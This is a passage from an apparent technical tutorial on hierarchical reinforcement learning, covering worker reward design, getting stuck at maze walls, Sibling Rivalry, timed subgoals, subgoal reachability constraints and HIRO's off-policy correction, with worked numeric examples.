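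Adding a constant to make this reward positive can be worse. If the subgoal ends when the worker reaches it, the worker stops receiving reward at that point, so it may collect more by staying just outside the threshold.

Lingering is well documented in agents that have no manager, and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects several cases. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, an agent circled a lagoon and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% more than human players on average, without finishing the race. In *StarCraft II*, agents rewarded for damaging enemies let the enemies' shields regenerate so they could damage them again. A worker reward of max(0, d − d′) would have the same flaw, because it rewards approaching and doesn't penalize retreating.

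**Reduction in distance.** The plain difference d − d′ does charge for retreating. Over an interval without discounting, the rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so the worker gains nothing from going back and forth. With discounting and no time limit, they add up to

d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …)

where d₀ is the starting distance and d₁, d₂ and so on are the distances after each step. The part in the second bracket is exactly what a negative-distance reward penalises. The two formulas therefore rank all behaviours in the same order, and a designer who switches from one to the other to get a worker away from a wall will be disappointed.

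**Cosine.** Vezhnevets and colleagues reward FuN's worker for following directions in the latent space. For each of the last c subgoals, the agent takes the cosine of the angle between that subgoal and the movement since the manager issued it, and it averages the results:

r_t = (1/c) Σ cos(s_t − s_{t−i}, g_{t−i}), for i from 1 to c

One reason to use directions as subgoals is that a worker can shift the latent state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point. But a reward based on cosine similarity ignores how far the worker moves. If the subgoal is (1, 0), a movement of (0.01, 0) scores 1, while (1, 0.2) scores 0.98. A worker that maximises this reward perfectly might therefore move in tiny steps along a straight line and never reach the doorway. Noise partly counteracts this because it easily changes the direction of a tiny movement.

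When Nachum and colleagues gave their agent a cosine reward, its success rate in the ant maze fell from 99% to 16%, with large differences between runs. They changed only the reward, so this is fair evidence that the cosine was a poor choice for the ant. They don't report how the worker failed, so creeping may not have been the cause.

### Why the ant stays at the wall

Suppose the manager sets the worker's subgoal to the task's own goal, (0, 16), and never changes it. As described in the first section, a greedy worker then walks up to the 8-unit-thick wall and stays there. At about (0, 4), it is 12 units from its subgoal, compared with 16 at the start and 22.6 at (16, 0), the first corner of the real route.

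More training may not help. Suppose the ant covers 0.1 units per step. If it goes to the wall and stays, its distances from the goal over 500 steps add up to about 6,080. If it follows the corridor to the goal, they add up to about 7,160, so the worker scores better by standing at the wall than by solving the maze. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, the discounted distances add up to about 1,270 for standing at the wall forever and about 1,400 for the first leg of the corridor alone.

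If the ant moves faster, at 1 unit per step, the totals over 500 steps are about 6,010 for the wall and 716 for the corridor, so a perfect maximiser takes the corridor. The wall is now only a local optimum, where small changes in behaviour make the score worse but a large change would improve it. A worker that learns by small improvements can still get stuck there.

The threshold reward has the right optimum even for the slow ant, but the margin is small. At γ = 0.99, the discounted return is −100 if the ant never arrives and −99.2 if it arrives after 480 steps. The reward also gives the worker no guidance on the way.

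A manager can avoid all this by setting each subgoal a short way along the corridor, but the basic method doesn't require it to. The manager that Nachum and colleagues trained can place a subgoal up to 10 units away along each axis, so when the worker is at the wall, the subgoal can be in the corridor on the other side of the block. The next section covers how to keep subgoals within reach.

### Sibling Rivalry

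A manager can get stuck at the same wall if its own reward is based on its distance to the goal. Nachum and colleagues observed this in SNN4HRL, which trains a manager on top of fixed, pre-trained skills. A dense distance reward didn't help much because the policy often settled quickly into a local optimum.

Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, propose a remedy called Sibling Rivalry. It starts from the naive distance reward, which the agent receives once, at the end of an episode: 1 if the final state s is within δ of the goal g, and −d(s, g) otherwise. They then add an anti-goal ḡ, a state to stay away from:

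r′ = 1 if d(s, g) ≤ δ, otherwise min[ 0, −d(s, g) + d(s, ḡ) ]

A designer who knew where the agent gets stuck could use that place as the anti-goal. Sibling Rivalry estimates it from the agent's own behaviour:

1. Run the current policy twice from the same start towards the same goal. These two runs are the sibling rollouts.
2. Score each rollout with r′, using the other's final state as its anti-goal.
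3. Always train on the rollout that ended farther from the goal.
4. Exclude the closer rollout, unless it reached the goal or the two ended within a distance ε of each other.

The maze shows why this works. Suppose one sibling ends at the wall, (0, 4). The other sibling's score depends on where it ends:

| Other sibling ends at | Distance to goal | Distance to first sibling | Naive reward | Sibling Rivalry reward |
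|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wall, (0, 4) | 12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |
| The start, (0, 0) | 16 | 4 | −16 | −12 |
| The corner, (16, 0) | 22.6 | 16.5 | −22.6 | −6.1 |

The corner scores lowest under the naive reward and highest under the new one. The exclusion rule also matters, because training on both siblings could reinforce ending at the wall. When one sibling ends at the corner and the other at the wall, the one at the wall gets min[0, −12 + 16.5] = 0, which is better than −6.1. With ε = 10, the setting for the ant maze, the siblings are too far apart, so the agent discards the rollout at the wall.

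If the other sibling ends at the starting point, the two are only 4 units apart, so the agent trains on both. The one at the wall gets −8 and the one at the starting point gets −12, so the agent still learns to approach the goal. Once both siblings regularly reach the goal, each gets 1 and r′ equals the sparse reward.

Trott and colleagues first tested a flat agent that moved a point through a 10-by-10 maze with many dead ends, running each method five times. With the naive distance reward, PPO, a standard on-policy algorithm, consistently got stuck in the same corridor and never reached the goal. With Sibling Rivalry, it learned to reach the goal in all five runs. Hindsight relabelling on the sparse reward succeeded in only one. Its relabelled goals were places the agent had already been, and what it learned there didn't carry over to the real goal.

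The ant-maze experiment used a hierarchy in which the manager set a new subgoal every 20 steps. The goal was always at the far end of the U-shaped corridor. The naive distance reward failed again, while Sibling Rivalry solved the maze. With a curiosity bonus, which rewards surprising transitions, the agent found a route in two of five runs. With hindsight relabelling, it eventually found the goal in three of the five, but never reliably.

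In all these agents, the worker learned from its distance to the subgoal, and only the manager's reward differed. The experiment therefore shows that Sibling Rivalry can keep a manager from getting stuck, but doesn't test it as a worker reward.

It also helps explain why Nachum and colleagues could train a manager on plain distance in a similar maze. Their targets were spread over the whole maze, so the manager could learn from nearby ones first. Trott and colleagues deliberately avoided spreading the targets this way, and note that doing so makes the problem considerably easier.

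### When distance discourages the necessary action

A distance reward can also fail where there is no wall. In another test from Trott and colleagues, a flat agent moves around a 13-by-13 grid and switches pixels on or off to copy a picture. The distance is the number of wrong pixels. Suppose 20 of the 169 pixels should be on. Turning on a random pixel is then wrong 88% of the time, so the agent quickly learns not to change any pixels. Agents trained with the naive distance reward made no progress, while those trained with Sibling Rivalry or hindsight relabelling learned the task.

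The same thing happened in a Minecraft task, where the agent had to build a given structure within 100 steps. With the naive distance, the agent stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. With Sibling Rivalry, it learned to build accurately and often matched the target exactly. This agent had no manager, and its reward was the change in distance after each block. Trott and colleagues present the task as a demonstration of scale and didn't compare other exploration methods on it.

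If most random pushes move a box away from its target, a worker rewarded for keeping the box close to the target could learn to leave it alone before learning to push it there.

Sibling Rivalry's main weakness is its dependence on ε. In the point maze, low values made the agent explore too much and progress slowly, while high values left it stuck in the same corridor as an agent trained with the naive reward. In U-shaped mazes with long sides, the method worked only if ε was carefully chosen. It also needs complete rollouts and an on-policy learner, and it discards some of its data. Using it to train a worker would require running each subgoal twice from the same state, which is easy in a simulator but hard on a robot. In two tests, siblings with different starting points worked about as well or better, so the starting states may only need to match approximately.

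### A worker that becomes too fast

The threshold reward favors faster workers, which is harmless in a maze where nothing else moves but causes trouble when timing matters. Suppose a drawbridge opens at step 30, and a half-trained worker takes 40 steps to get there. The manager learns that "go to the bridge" works. The worker then improves, arrives at step 20 and hits the closed bridge, so the task reward falls even though the worker's own reward has risen.

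*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals* (Gürtler, Büchler and Martius, 2021) documents this with HAC, whose worker uses the −1/0 threshold reward. In one task, the agent has to trigger a moving platform at the right moment so that it can ride the platform later. HAC's average success rate levelled off at around 40%. Some runs learned the task, but then usually got worse quickly as the worker sped up. In a tennis task, HAC at first returned a few balls to the target area, but its performance declined after about 1.5 million steps.

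Their method, HiTS, has the manager choose a time as well as a place. A timed subgoal is a pair (g, Δt), where Δt is the number of steps until the worker should be at g. It counts down by one at every step, and the worker's reward is

r = 1 if the worker is close enough to g when Δt reaches 0, otherwise 0

The worker gets no extra reward for reaching a subgoal early, so it has no incentive to rush. When the countdown ends, the manager chooses another subgoal, whether or not the worker reached the last one. The manager receives a small penalty for each subgoal, which discourages it from issuing one at every step.

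This reward is itself sparse, so HiTS relabels past experience. If the worker was in some state after n steps, the agent stores the attempt as if the subgoal had been to reach that state with Δt = n. Slow and clumsy attempts then become correct examples of how to reach a state at a particular time.

HiTS reached about 86% on the platform task and about 40% on tennis after 20 million steps, but its results varied a lot between runs on both. In a drawbridge task, the agent controls a ship that can't slow down. HiTS learned to wait before unfurling the sails, while a flat agent learned to unfurl them immediately and HAC did even worse. HiTS also beat HAC on two of three standard tasks without moving obstacles, so having to choose the timing as well didn't hurt its performance there.

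The countdown is important. HAC performed worse on the platform task when Gürtler and colleagues added an absolute time to its subgoals. A worker that missed the time for a subgoal kept pursuing it until it ran out of steps, even though the subgoal was no longer achievable.

Timed subgoals give the manager one more thing to learn, and the worker has to learn to reach them slowly as well as quickly. The theory behind HiTS assumes that the moving parts of the environment are unaffected by the agent, or that the agent affects them only rarely, such as when a racket hits a ball. HiTS still did well on a task that breaks this assumption, catching a ball on a string in a cup. Timed subgoals also don't solve the posture problem.

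### Measuring distance in steps

If straight-line distance causes the wall problem, the worker can use a temporal distance instead, like those in the previous section. In *Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Distance Gradient*, Jiang and Qin (2020) train an agent to reduce such a distance, D(s, g), defined as the smallest number of steps from state s to goal g. They learn it without a discount, which keeps long distances distinct from one another.

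For the slow ant, D is 480 at the start, 520 at the wall and 320 at the first corner. A worker that reduces D therefore walks away from the wall and along the corridor.

The difficulty is getting accurate estimates. The agent can't know that the corridor leads to the goal until it has experience of all its parts, and in a sparse-reward task that experience is what it lacks. Jiang and Qin found that their agent still tended to head straight for the goal in a four-room grid and hit an obstacle. They added a search for a bridge point b, a state for which

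D(s, b) + D(b, g) < D(s, g)

The agent goes to b first and then to the goal. With exact distances, no b would make the route shorter, because a shortest path can't be longer than a path through b. The search can succeed only where the distance estimates are inconsistent, so it serves to find and correct errors. It could equally send the agent to a place that looks close to the goal only because of an error.

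One of their experiments, on a robot arm, used straight-line distance instead of the learned distance, so it supports their method of training the policy but not their distance estimates. For workers, a learned distance is most promising over short ranges, where the agent soon has plenty of data, but it doesn't address speed or posture.

### Guidance that leaves the optimum alone

Another option is to keep the threshold reward and add guidance that cancels out over time. Let Φ(s) = −d(s, g) be the potential of state s, and add

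γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward at each step. Over n steps, the discounted additions sum to γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s₀), because everything in between cancels. The worker can't change the starting potential, and the other term vanishes as n grows. In the long run, all behaviours therefore receive the same total bonus, and the best policy is the one that the threshold reward already favoured.

This argument fails when a subgoal lasts only ten steps. At γ = 0.99, the leftover term is still 90% of the final distance, so a worker whose return stops when the subgoal ends is again better off at the wall than at the corner. The designer can fix this by setting the potential to zero at the end of the subgoal. Every behaviour then gets the same bonus over the interval, wherever the worker finishes.

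These results follow from the algebra, and the experiments above don't test them on a worker. The method preserves the threshold reward's faults, including its bias toward speed. The wall is no longer the best place to be, but the potential still rises on the way there, so a worker that has never been round the corner may keep trying the wall. Using the negative of a learned step distance as the potential would reduce that problem, and errors in the estimated distance would slow learning without changing the optimum.

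### A share of the task's reward

Dayan and Hinton hid the task's reward from the lower levels completely. Vezhnevets and colleagues instead had the worker maximise R + αr, where R is the task's reward, r is the reward for following the manager, and α sets how much r counts.

Suppose the goal is ten steps away, at right angles to the direction the manager has chosen, and reaching it gives a reward of 1. Ignoring discounting, the worker gets about 10α for following the manager for ten steps and 1 for going to the goal instead. If α is below 0.1, it goes to the goal, which is useful when the manager has chosen the wrong direction. With a higher α, it follows the manager and misses the goal.

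When the worker disobeys, the manager's subgoal also gets false credit for the outcome. Dayan and Hinton avoided this by updating a manager only when the levels below obeyed it. A manager that credits the subgoal it issued is exposed to the problem. FuN is partly protected because its manager's update turns the subgoal towards the direction in which the agent actually moved.

The mixture doesn't help before the first success, because R is zero everywhere the agent has been. Until then, the worker has the same incentives as under r alone, including any incentive to stand at a wall. After the first success, the worker starts to learn the location of one particular goal, which makes it less reusable, as exit rewards also do.

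Relying entirely on the task's reward can be even worse. Nachum and colleagues tried several versions of option-critic on the ant, and none worked reasonably well. They suspect this was mainly because the options learned only from the task's reward, which made it hard to learn to walk. Most workers therefore need some reward of their own, and the task's share of the worker's reward is best kept small or introduced after the agent has found the goal.

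## Keeping the manager's subgoals reachable and useful

Even a good worker reward doesn't help if the manager picks bad subgoals. The manager's reward depends on where the ant goes, not on whether it reaches its subgoal, so it gives the manager no incentive to pick subgoals the worker can reach.

### Why an impossible subgoal can pay

Suppose the ant is at (0, 0), covers 1 unit per step and gets a new subgoal every ten steps (c = 10). Given the subgoal (10, 0), it walks ten units along the corridor. The subgoal (100, 0) is far outside the maze, but a worker rewarded for getting closer to it still moves the ant right, to about (10, 0). The manager's buffer stores the same task reward and nearly the same final state for both subgoals.

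The impossible subgoal can even work better, because it sets the worker's direction without giving it a reason to slow down. A worker with a negative-distance reward learns to brake near its target, so it may slow down before (10, 0) but not on the way to (100, 0).

An unreachable subgoal is harmless in an open corridor, but if there is a wall in the way, the ant gets stuck. With a threshold reward, the worker gets −1 at every step of an impossible subgoal whatever it does, so it can't learn from the attempt which actions were better. The manager also has to search through many more subgoals.

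### Four faults and their signs

A manager can fail in several ways that look similar in the task's score but different in the logs:

| The manager's subgoals | Worker's success rate | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachable | Near zero, even late in training | The ant is still far from the subgoal when time runs out; subgoals lie inside walls or off the map |
| Already satisfied | Near 100% | Success comes at the first step, and the ant barely moves between decisions |
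| Always the final goal | Low until the ant is close to the goal | The target matches the task's goal and moves when the goal moves |
| One constant subgoal | Can be high or low | The output is the same from very different states and for different goals |

HIRO's manager outputs a displacement from the ant's current position, which can hide the last two faults. If the manager always outputs (10, 0), the absolute target still changes as the ant moves. If it always aims at the final goal, the displacement changes as the ant moves, but the absolute target stays the same. The logs should therefore include both the displacement and the absolute target.

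Some of these patterns can also be correct. A constant displacement is right in a straight corridor, and the final goal is the right subgoal once the ant is near it. But if the manager also outputs the final goal when the ant is far away, the worker has to solve the whole task, as a flat agent would.

Naming a subgoal beyond the worker's reach can still be a reasonable way to start, and is a fault only if it persists. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and Saenko, 2018) gives a worked example with five squares in a row. It assumes that the manager names square 5 until it finds a subgoal with a higher value. The worker always moves right and has two steps per subgoal. During the second episode, the manager learns to name square 3 first.

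### Ten steps in the maze

From (0, 0), the corridor extends 4 units to the left, 4 units up and down, and 20 units to the right. If we treat the ant as a point, it can reach any spot in the corridor within 10 units in one interval, a region of about 110 square units. HIRO's manager can set subgoals up to 10 units away along each axis, which form a square with an area of 400 square units. Nearly three quarters of its possible subgoals are therefore out of reach.

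Limiting the straight-line distance to a subgoal doesn't solve this. From the wall at (0, 4), the point (0, 14) is 10 units away, but the ant needs over 30 steps to get there. A useful limit has to be on the number of steps needed to reach the subgoal.

The size of the limit matters too. Suppose the worker stops at each subgoal and waits for the next decision:

| Furthest subgoal allowed | Decisions to cover 48 units | Steps used |
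|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 96 | 960 |
| 1 unit | 48 | 480 |
| 2 units | 24 | 240 |
| 5 units | 10 | 100 |
| 10 units | 5 | 50 |

With the tightest limit, the ant can't finish within a 500-step episode even if every decision is perfect. Letting the manager choose again as soon as the worker arrives removes the wait, but credit for the reward still has to pass back through more decisions.

If the limit on subgoal distance is too loose, the wall problem returns for a worker that follows straight-line distance. With a limit of 50 steps, the manager can choose the final goal as its first subgoal, because the ant can reach it in 48 steps.

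### Subgoal testing

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) introduced subgoal testing as part of HAC to correct a side effect of how HAC trains its manager. When the worker misses a subgoal, HAC stores the attempt as if the manager had chosen the position the ant actually reached (the next section explains why). The stored subgoals are therefore all within reach, and the manager's value network gets no feedback on distant ones. If the network overestimates the value of a distant subgoal, the manager can choose it repeatedly without the estimate ever changing.

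Testing supplies the missing feedback:

1. After the manager picks a subgoal, the agent decides at random whether to test it. The designer sets the fraction of subgoals to test, λ.
2. During a test, the worker follows its current policy exactly, without exploration noise, for at most H steps.
3. If it misses, the manager's buffer receives an extra transition with the original subgoal, a reward of −H and a discount of 0.

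The zero discount makes the learning target exactly −H, whatever happens afterwards. HAC's manager normally gets −1 for each subgoal that doesn't complete the task and has at most H attempts, so a missed subgoal test carries the same penalty as H failed attempts.

Suppose H is 10. If a subgoal is too far away for any worker to reach, the manager's buffer contains only penalties for it, and its estimated value moves towards −10. If the current worker reaches the subgoal reliably, testing has little effect. Other subgoals are out of the current worker's reliable reach, but a better worker could reach them. If the value of such a subgoal would be −3 from ordinary transitions alone, and one transition in ten is a penalty, the average is −3.7. The manager then slightly favours subgoals that the current worker already reaches. Levy and colleagues expect penalties to be the minority, because HAC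 stores an ordinary transition after every subgoal but a penalty only after a failed test.

Turning off exploration noise makes the subgoal test fairer. A worker that reaches a subgoal 95% of the time without noise might reach it only 50% of the time with noise, and the manager would then be penalised for a good subgoal. In ablations, subgoal testing significantly outperformed both no testing and a version that penalised every missed subgoal, including misses made with exploration noise.

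A high λ can slow the worker's learning, because the worker doesn't explore during a test. Testing can also give the manager contradictory feedback when the ant reaches a place in one episode and misses it in a later test. Levy and colleagues expect these conflicts to average out and to fade as the worker improves.

The tabular version of HAC for small grids doesn't need subgoal testing because it starts every value at or below the worst possible return. An untried distant subgoal therefore never has a higher value than one that has worked.

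A subgoal that is already satisfied passes any test of whether the worker can reach it. HAC discourages such subgoals only through the reward of −1 for each decision. Penalties can also fail to make a large subgoal space manageable, as Dwiel and colleagues found when they added a useless coordinate.

### The adjacency constraint

The adjacency constraint of Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, restricts the manager to nearby subgoals from the start. They define the shortest transition distance, d(s, s′), as the expected number of steps from s to s′ under the fastest possible policy. The k-step adjacent region of a state s is then

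{ g : d(s, g) ≤ k }

where k is the same as the subgoal interval c. For the ant at (0, 0), this is the 110-square-unit region from the maze example.

Their main theorem shows that the restriction does not lower the task's return if the environment is deterministic, every state is reachable from every other, and the worker always takes a shortest path. Suppose the manager picks a subgoal 48 steps away, and let the surrogate be the state ten steps along a shortest path to it. Those ten steps must also be a shortest path to the surrogate, because a quicker route to it would shorten the whole path. A worker aiming for the surrogate can therefore take the same ten actions as one aiming for the distant subgoal. Replacing every distant subgoal in this way leaves the return unchanged.

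In practice, workers don't fully meet these conditions. The proof treats each subgoal as a single state, but an x,y subgoal doesn't specify posture. The proof also assumes that the worker moves toward its target as fast as possible, so it doesn't cover a worker that brakes.

In a stochastic environment, the restriction can reduce the return. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adjacency Constraint for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, bound the loss using a transition mismatch rate, μ. Take any subgoal and the distribution of states it leads to after k steps. Now draw a state from that distribution, make it the new subgoal and start again. μ is the largest change this can cause in the probability of ending in any particular state. In a deterministic environment it is 0. The bound simplifies to

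μ k R_max / [ 2(1 − γ)² ]

where R_max is the largest reward per step. The largest possible return is k R_max / (1 − γ), so the loss is at most a fraction μ / [2(1 − γ)] of it.

Suppose the worker can aim for A or B and reaches its target 90% of the time, otherwise ending up at the other. Aiming for A gives a 90% chance of reaching A. Drawing the target at random instead, A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, lowers that chance to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so μ is at least 0.08. With γ = 0.99, the bound is at least four times the largest possible return, so it guarantees nothing. The actual loss may well be zero, since A is within reach and the manager could keep choosing it as the subgoal. The bound also assumes an optimal worker and a manager's reward that depends only on where each interval starts and ends.

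### Learning which places are adjacent

The agent can't compute shortest transition distances without a model of the environment. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide the ant's map into 1-by-1 cells and keep a table of all pairs of visited cells. Every pair starts at 0 and changes to 1 once the ant has travelled between them within k steps. The table combines trips by many versions of the worker, so it can record the fastest trip any of them made.

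A network ψ then learns to place adjacent cells close together in a new space. For a pair of cells i and j with table entry l, its loss is

l · max(0, ‖ψ(i) − ψ(j)‖ − ε) + (1 − l) · max(0, ε + δ − ‖ψ(i) − ψ(j)‖)

With their settings of ε = 1 and δ = 0.2, adjacent pairs should end up at most 1 apart and all others at least 1.2 apart. The manager's own loss includes an extra term:

η · max(0, ‖ψ(s) − ψ(g)‖ − ε)

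This term is zero for subgoals within the limit. When a subgoal exceeds the limit, the gradient pushes it back towards the allowed region, which gives the manager more to learn from than a penalty does. With η = 20, the term strongly discourages subgoals beyond the limit but does not rule them out.

The table matters because cells on opposite sides of a wall rarely appear in the same short stretch of experience. A network trained directly on pairs from recorded trajectories, without the table, did much worse. A version with perfect adjacency information did about as well as the learned one. Replacing the extra loss term with a penalty of −1 for each non-adjacent subgoal also reduced performance.

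HRAC beat HIRO and three other hierarchical agents on four of five tasks and roughly matched HIRO on the fifth, a grid maze with dense rewards. Each result is an average over five runs. In the sparse-reward ant maze, the ant started each episode at a random position, sometimes close to the goal, which made the first success easier to find than it would be from a distant fixed start.

The follow-up paper added a block-pushing task and two robot-arm tasks, and HRAC again did better than HIRO. The robot-arm agents had no learned worker and instead repeated the manager's output for several steps. Plots from the ant maze also showed that HRAC placed far fewer subgoals inside walls. Adding random noise to the ant's position at every step, with a standard deviation of up to 0.1 units, made little difference to HRAC's final performance in two of the three tasks tested with noise.

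### Landmarks and waypoints

Splitting the trip into short stages can also make a distant subgoal reachable. Landmark methods plan the trip on a graph of places, as GAS does, with an estimated distance for each edge. When the manager sets a subgoal, Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest route, and the worker follows it one waypoint at a time.

*Strict Subgoal Execution* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how the main methods differ. DHRL and NGTE choose landmarks from states the agent has visited, each as far as possible from those already chosen, so the landmarks are real places but can't lie in unexplored territory. BEAG places landmarks on a regular grid over the whole map, which speeds up exploration but puts some inside walls. HIGL keeps a learned manager and uses landmarks to guide its choice of subgoals.

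Many of these methods get travel costs from the worker's value estimates, Q. Discounting compresses long distances in these estimates, as it does in temporal-distance spaces. If the worker receives −1 per step, the number of steps is

n = log_γ( 1 + (1 − γ)Q )

At γ = 0.99, a value estimate that is too low by 0.5 makes a 10-step trip appear to take about 10.6 steps and a 480-step trip about 577. Adding up estimates for short stages is therefore more reliable than making a single long-range estimate.

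However, an error in a short edge can be serious. If the graph contains a short edge through a wall, the planner keeps sending the worker there until something increases that edge's weight.

### Strict Subgoal Execution

Hwang and colleagues' own method, SSE, combines a graph with a strict rule: if the worker misses a subgoal, the episode ends. The manager's buffer then receives one of three kinds of transition:

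- If the worker reaches the subgoal, the buffer stores the reward collected on the way, and the episode continues.
- If the worker misses, it stores the original subgoal with a reward of 0 and no future.
- If the worker reached at least one waypoint before failing, it also stores the last one as if the manager had chosen it, with the reward collected up to that point.

A missed subgoal therefore has a value of 0. Once the agent has found a reward, this strongly favours subgoals that the agent can reach and that lead to the reward. Before then, reached subgoals also have a value of 0, so the rule doesn't help the manager choose. For this stage, SSE relies on a separate exploration policy, which chooses with equal probability among the final goal, the manager's currently preferred subgoal and the least-visited part of the map.

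SSE also makes unreliable places more expensive to travel through. It multiplies the cost of an edge by

max(1, 5ρ)

where ρ is the share of episodes passing through the edge's destination that ended in failure. (The factor 5 is the usual setting.) A failure rate of 20% changes nothing, while 60% triples the cost. The planner then prefers a detour, but it can still use a narrow passage if there is no other way.

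The manager's discount is only 0.4 per decision, so a reward that arrives with the third decision keeps 16% of its value. This favours making very few decisions. In the U-shaped maze, the trained manager outputs the final goal once as its subgoal, and the planner supplies the waypoints. Outputting the final goal directly would be a fault in an agent without a planner.

On nine ant and robot-arm tasks with fixed goals, Hwang and colleagues report that SSE did better overall than seven other methods. They give exact numbers for two tasks:

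| Task | Method | Episodes to 60% success | Seconds per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with a bottleneck | SSE | 432 | 5.9 |
| | BEAG | 425 | 6.5 |
| | NGTE | 726 | 12.7 |
| Key, then goal | SSE | 1,658 | 18.1 |
| | BEAG | Never | 57.3 |
| | NGTE | Never | 119.1 |

In the bottleneck maze, SSE has almost no advantage over BEAG, which has no manager. Multiplying the two columns gives about 43 minutes of computation for SSE and 46 for BEAG. SSE has a clearer advantage in the key task, because the agent has to fetch the key before reaching the goal gives any reward, and BEAG has no high-level policy that could direct it to do so.

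In a harder version with two keys, SSE learned to finish in three decisions, one for each key and one for the goal. It failed to learn this task with an ordinary replay buffer or with hindsight relabelling in place of the strict rule. SSE therefore needed the rule, though other designs may not.

The comparison favours SSE in some ways. Hwang and colleagues tuned SSE's settings for each task but ran the other methods with their published settings. The agent also knows the boundaries of the map, observes whether it has each key and earns a reward for picking one up. Ending an episode after every miss is easy in a simulator, but on a robot someone has to reset the scene.

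HRAC was among the methods that struggled in these experiments, even though it was designed to keep subgoals reachable. A manager can choose only reachable subgoals and still never lead the agent to new states.

### Do limits hold the manager back?

The manager can largely do without the distant targets that all these methods forbid, even when such targets would help steer the worker. By the surrogate argument, it can instead set the subgoal at the place the ant would reach in ten steps while heading for the distant target. However, a worker that brakes near its subgoals will slow down for this nearer one, so the ant no longer arrives at full speed. A designer can reduce this loss by letting the manager choose the next subgoal shortly before the worker arrives, or by including speed in the subgoal.

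The more serious objection is that a limit restricts the manager to what the worker can reach while it is still learning. If an early worker moves only 0.1 units per step, it can cover at most 1 unit in ten steps, and the maze takes 48 decisions. At 0.5 units per step, the limit could grow to 5 units and the number of decisions could fall to 10.

HRAC's limit can widen in this way because entries in its table change from 0 to 1 but never back. However, it widens only if the ant makes longer trips. If the manager sets subgoals only 1 unit away and the worker stops at each one, the ant never covers 2 units in ten steps, however fast it has become, so the table never records that a longer trip is possible. The random noise that Zhang and colleagues add to the manager's subgoals can produce longer trips. A designer could also occasionally allow subgoals at twice the current limit.

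A table that only grows can also overstate what the worker can reach, because one lucky trip permanently marks two cells as adjacent, even if the worker succeeds only once in a hundred attempts. Measured success rates would show that the trip is unreliable, provided they describe the current worker. SSE calculates failure rates from running totals, so old failures continue to affect them. If 80 of the first 100 episodes through a place fail and only 5 of the next 100 do, the recorded rate is still 42.5%, and the planner more than doubles the cost of a place where the worker now rarely fails. Counting only the most recent attempts would let the limit adjust as the worker gets better or worse.

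## Training both levels while each changes

As the worker learns, any record of its past behavior goes out of date. This affects SSE's failure counts and also the manager's replay buffer, which is full of such records. Each entry contains a state s, the subgoal g that the manager chose there, the reward the agent collected, and the state s′ where it ended up. After more training, the same subgoal from the same state leads somewhere else, so the entry no longer matches what that choice would bring. This problem is called non-stationarity between levels, and Klissarov and colleagues still list it among the field's challenges.

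The worker's own experience doesn't become outdated in this way, because joint torques that once moved the ant from s to s′ will do so again, whichever policy picks them. The manager's actions are subgoals, and their effect depends on the worker that carries them out.

Levy and colleagues distinguish two causes: the worker's policy changes with every update, and the worker adds random noise to its actions to explore. Because of the noise, the manager learns to direct a less precise worker than the one it will direct after training.

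Much of the data can be stale. In HIRO, each level has a buffer of its latest 200,000 transitions. The worker adds one per step, so its buffer covers 200,000 steps. The manager adds one every ten steps, so its buffer covers 2 million steps, and the worker has been updated 2 million times since the oldest entry was added.

### HIRO's correction, worked on a line

Suppose an agent starts at 0 on a line, and the manager's subgoal is the distance the agent should move in one step. The worker is only partly trained and moves half that distance. The manager sets a subgoal of 2, and the agent moves to 1 and finds a reward there. The worker then learns to move the full distance. If the manager relies on this earlier experience, it sets a subgoal of 2 again, and the agent lands past the reward.

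Nachum and colleagues correct the entry by finding a subgoal for which the current worker would have done what the old one did:

1. Take an entry from the manager's buffer, along with the c states and actions recorded during the interval.
2. Assemble ten candidate subgoals: the original, the displacement the agent actually achieved, and eight random draws from a normal distribution centred on that displacement. For the ant's x and y coordinates, the standard deviation is 5 units.
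3. Run through the recorded states with each candidate, carrying it forward by HIRO's usual rule, g_{i+1} = s_i + g_i − s_{i+1}. At each state, compare the current worker's action, μ(s_i, g_i), with the recorded action a_i.
4. Train the manager on the entry with the best-scoring candidate in place of the original subgoal. The reward and the final state stay as they were.

The score is

−½ Σ ‖a_i − μ(s_i, g_i)‖²

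Apart from a constant, this is the logarithm of the probability that the current worker, with its exploration noise, would produce the recorded actions.

In the line example, the recorded action is a move of 1. The new worker would move 2 if given the original subgoal of 2, so that subgoal scores −½(1 − 2)² = −0.5. A subgoal of 1 scores −½(1 − 1)² = 0. HIRO therefore changes the subgoal in the entry from 2 to 1. The entry now records that asking for 1 earns the reward, which is correct for the new worker.

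Choosing from ten candidates gives only an approximate label. Suppose the new worker moves 80% of the requested distance, so the right label is 1.25. The achieved displacement, 1, scores −0.02, and only a random candidate between 1 and 1.5 would beat it. With a standard deviation of 5, the chance that at least one of the eight random candidates falls in that range is about 28%. If the subgoal has more coordinates, a candidate has to be close in all of them at once. There may also be no good label, because no subgoal would make a trained worker move as erratically as the untrained one did.

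### How much the correction helped

Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on three navigation tasks and one collecting task. In Ant Push, the ant has to walk around a movable block and push it aside, because walking straight ahead pushes the block into its path. In Ant Fall, the ant has to push a block into a chasm and cross on top of the block. An agent trained without the correction often did quite well, but the correction helped significantly on Push and Fall. The paper reports this comparison only as learning curves, with ten runs per task.

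They also tried other corrections. The textbook remedy for old data is importance weighting, which multiplies each target by

Π μ(a_i | s_i, g_i) / μ_old(a_i | s_i, g_i)

where μ_old is the worker that collected the data. This is right on average, but it multiplies ten ratios. If each ratio is 0.5, the weight is about 0.001, and if each is 1.5, it is about 58, so a few entries dominate the training. It didn't work well in practice. Neither looking for a subgoal that brings the weight close to 1 nor assuming that the worker always reaches its target beat the simple score in preliminary tests.

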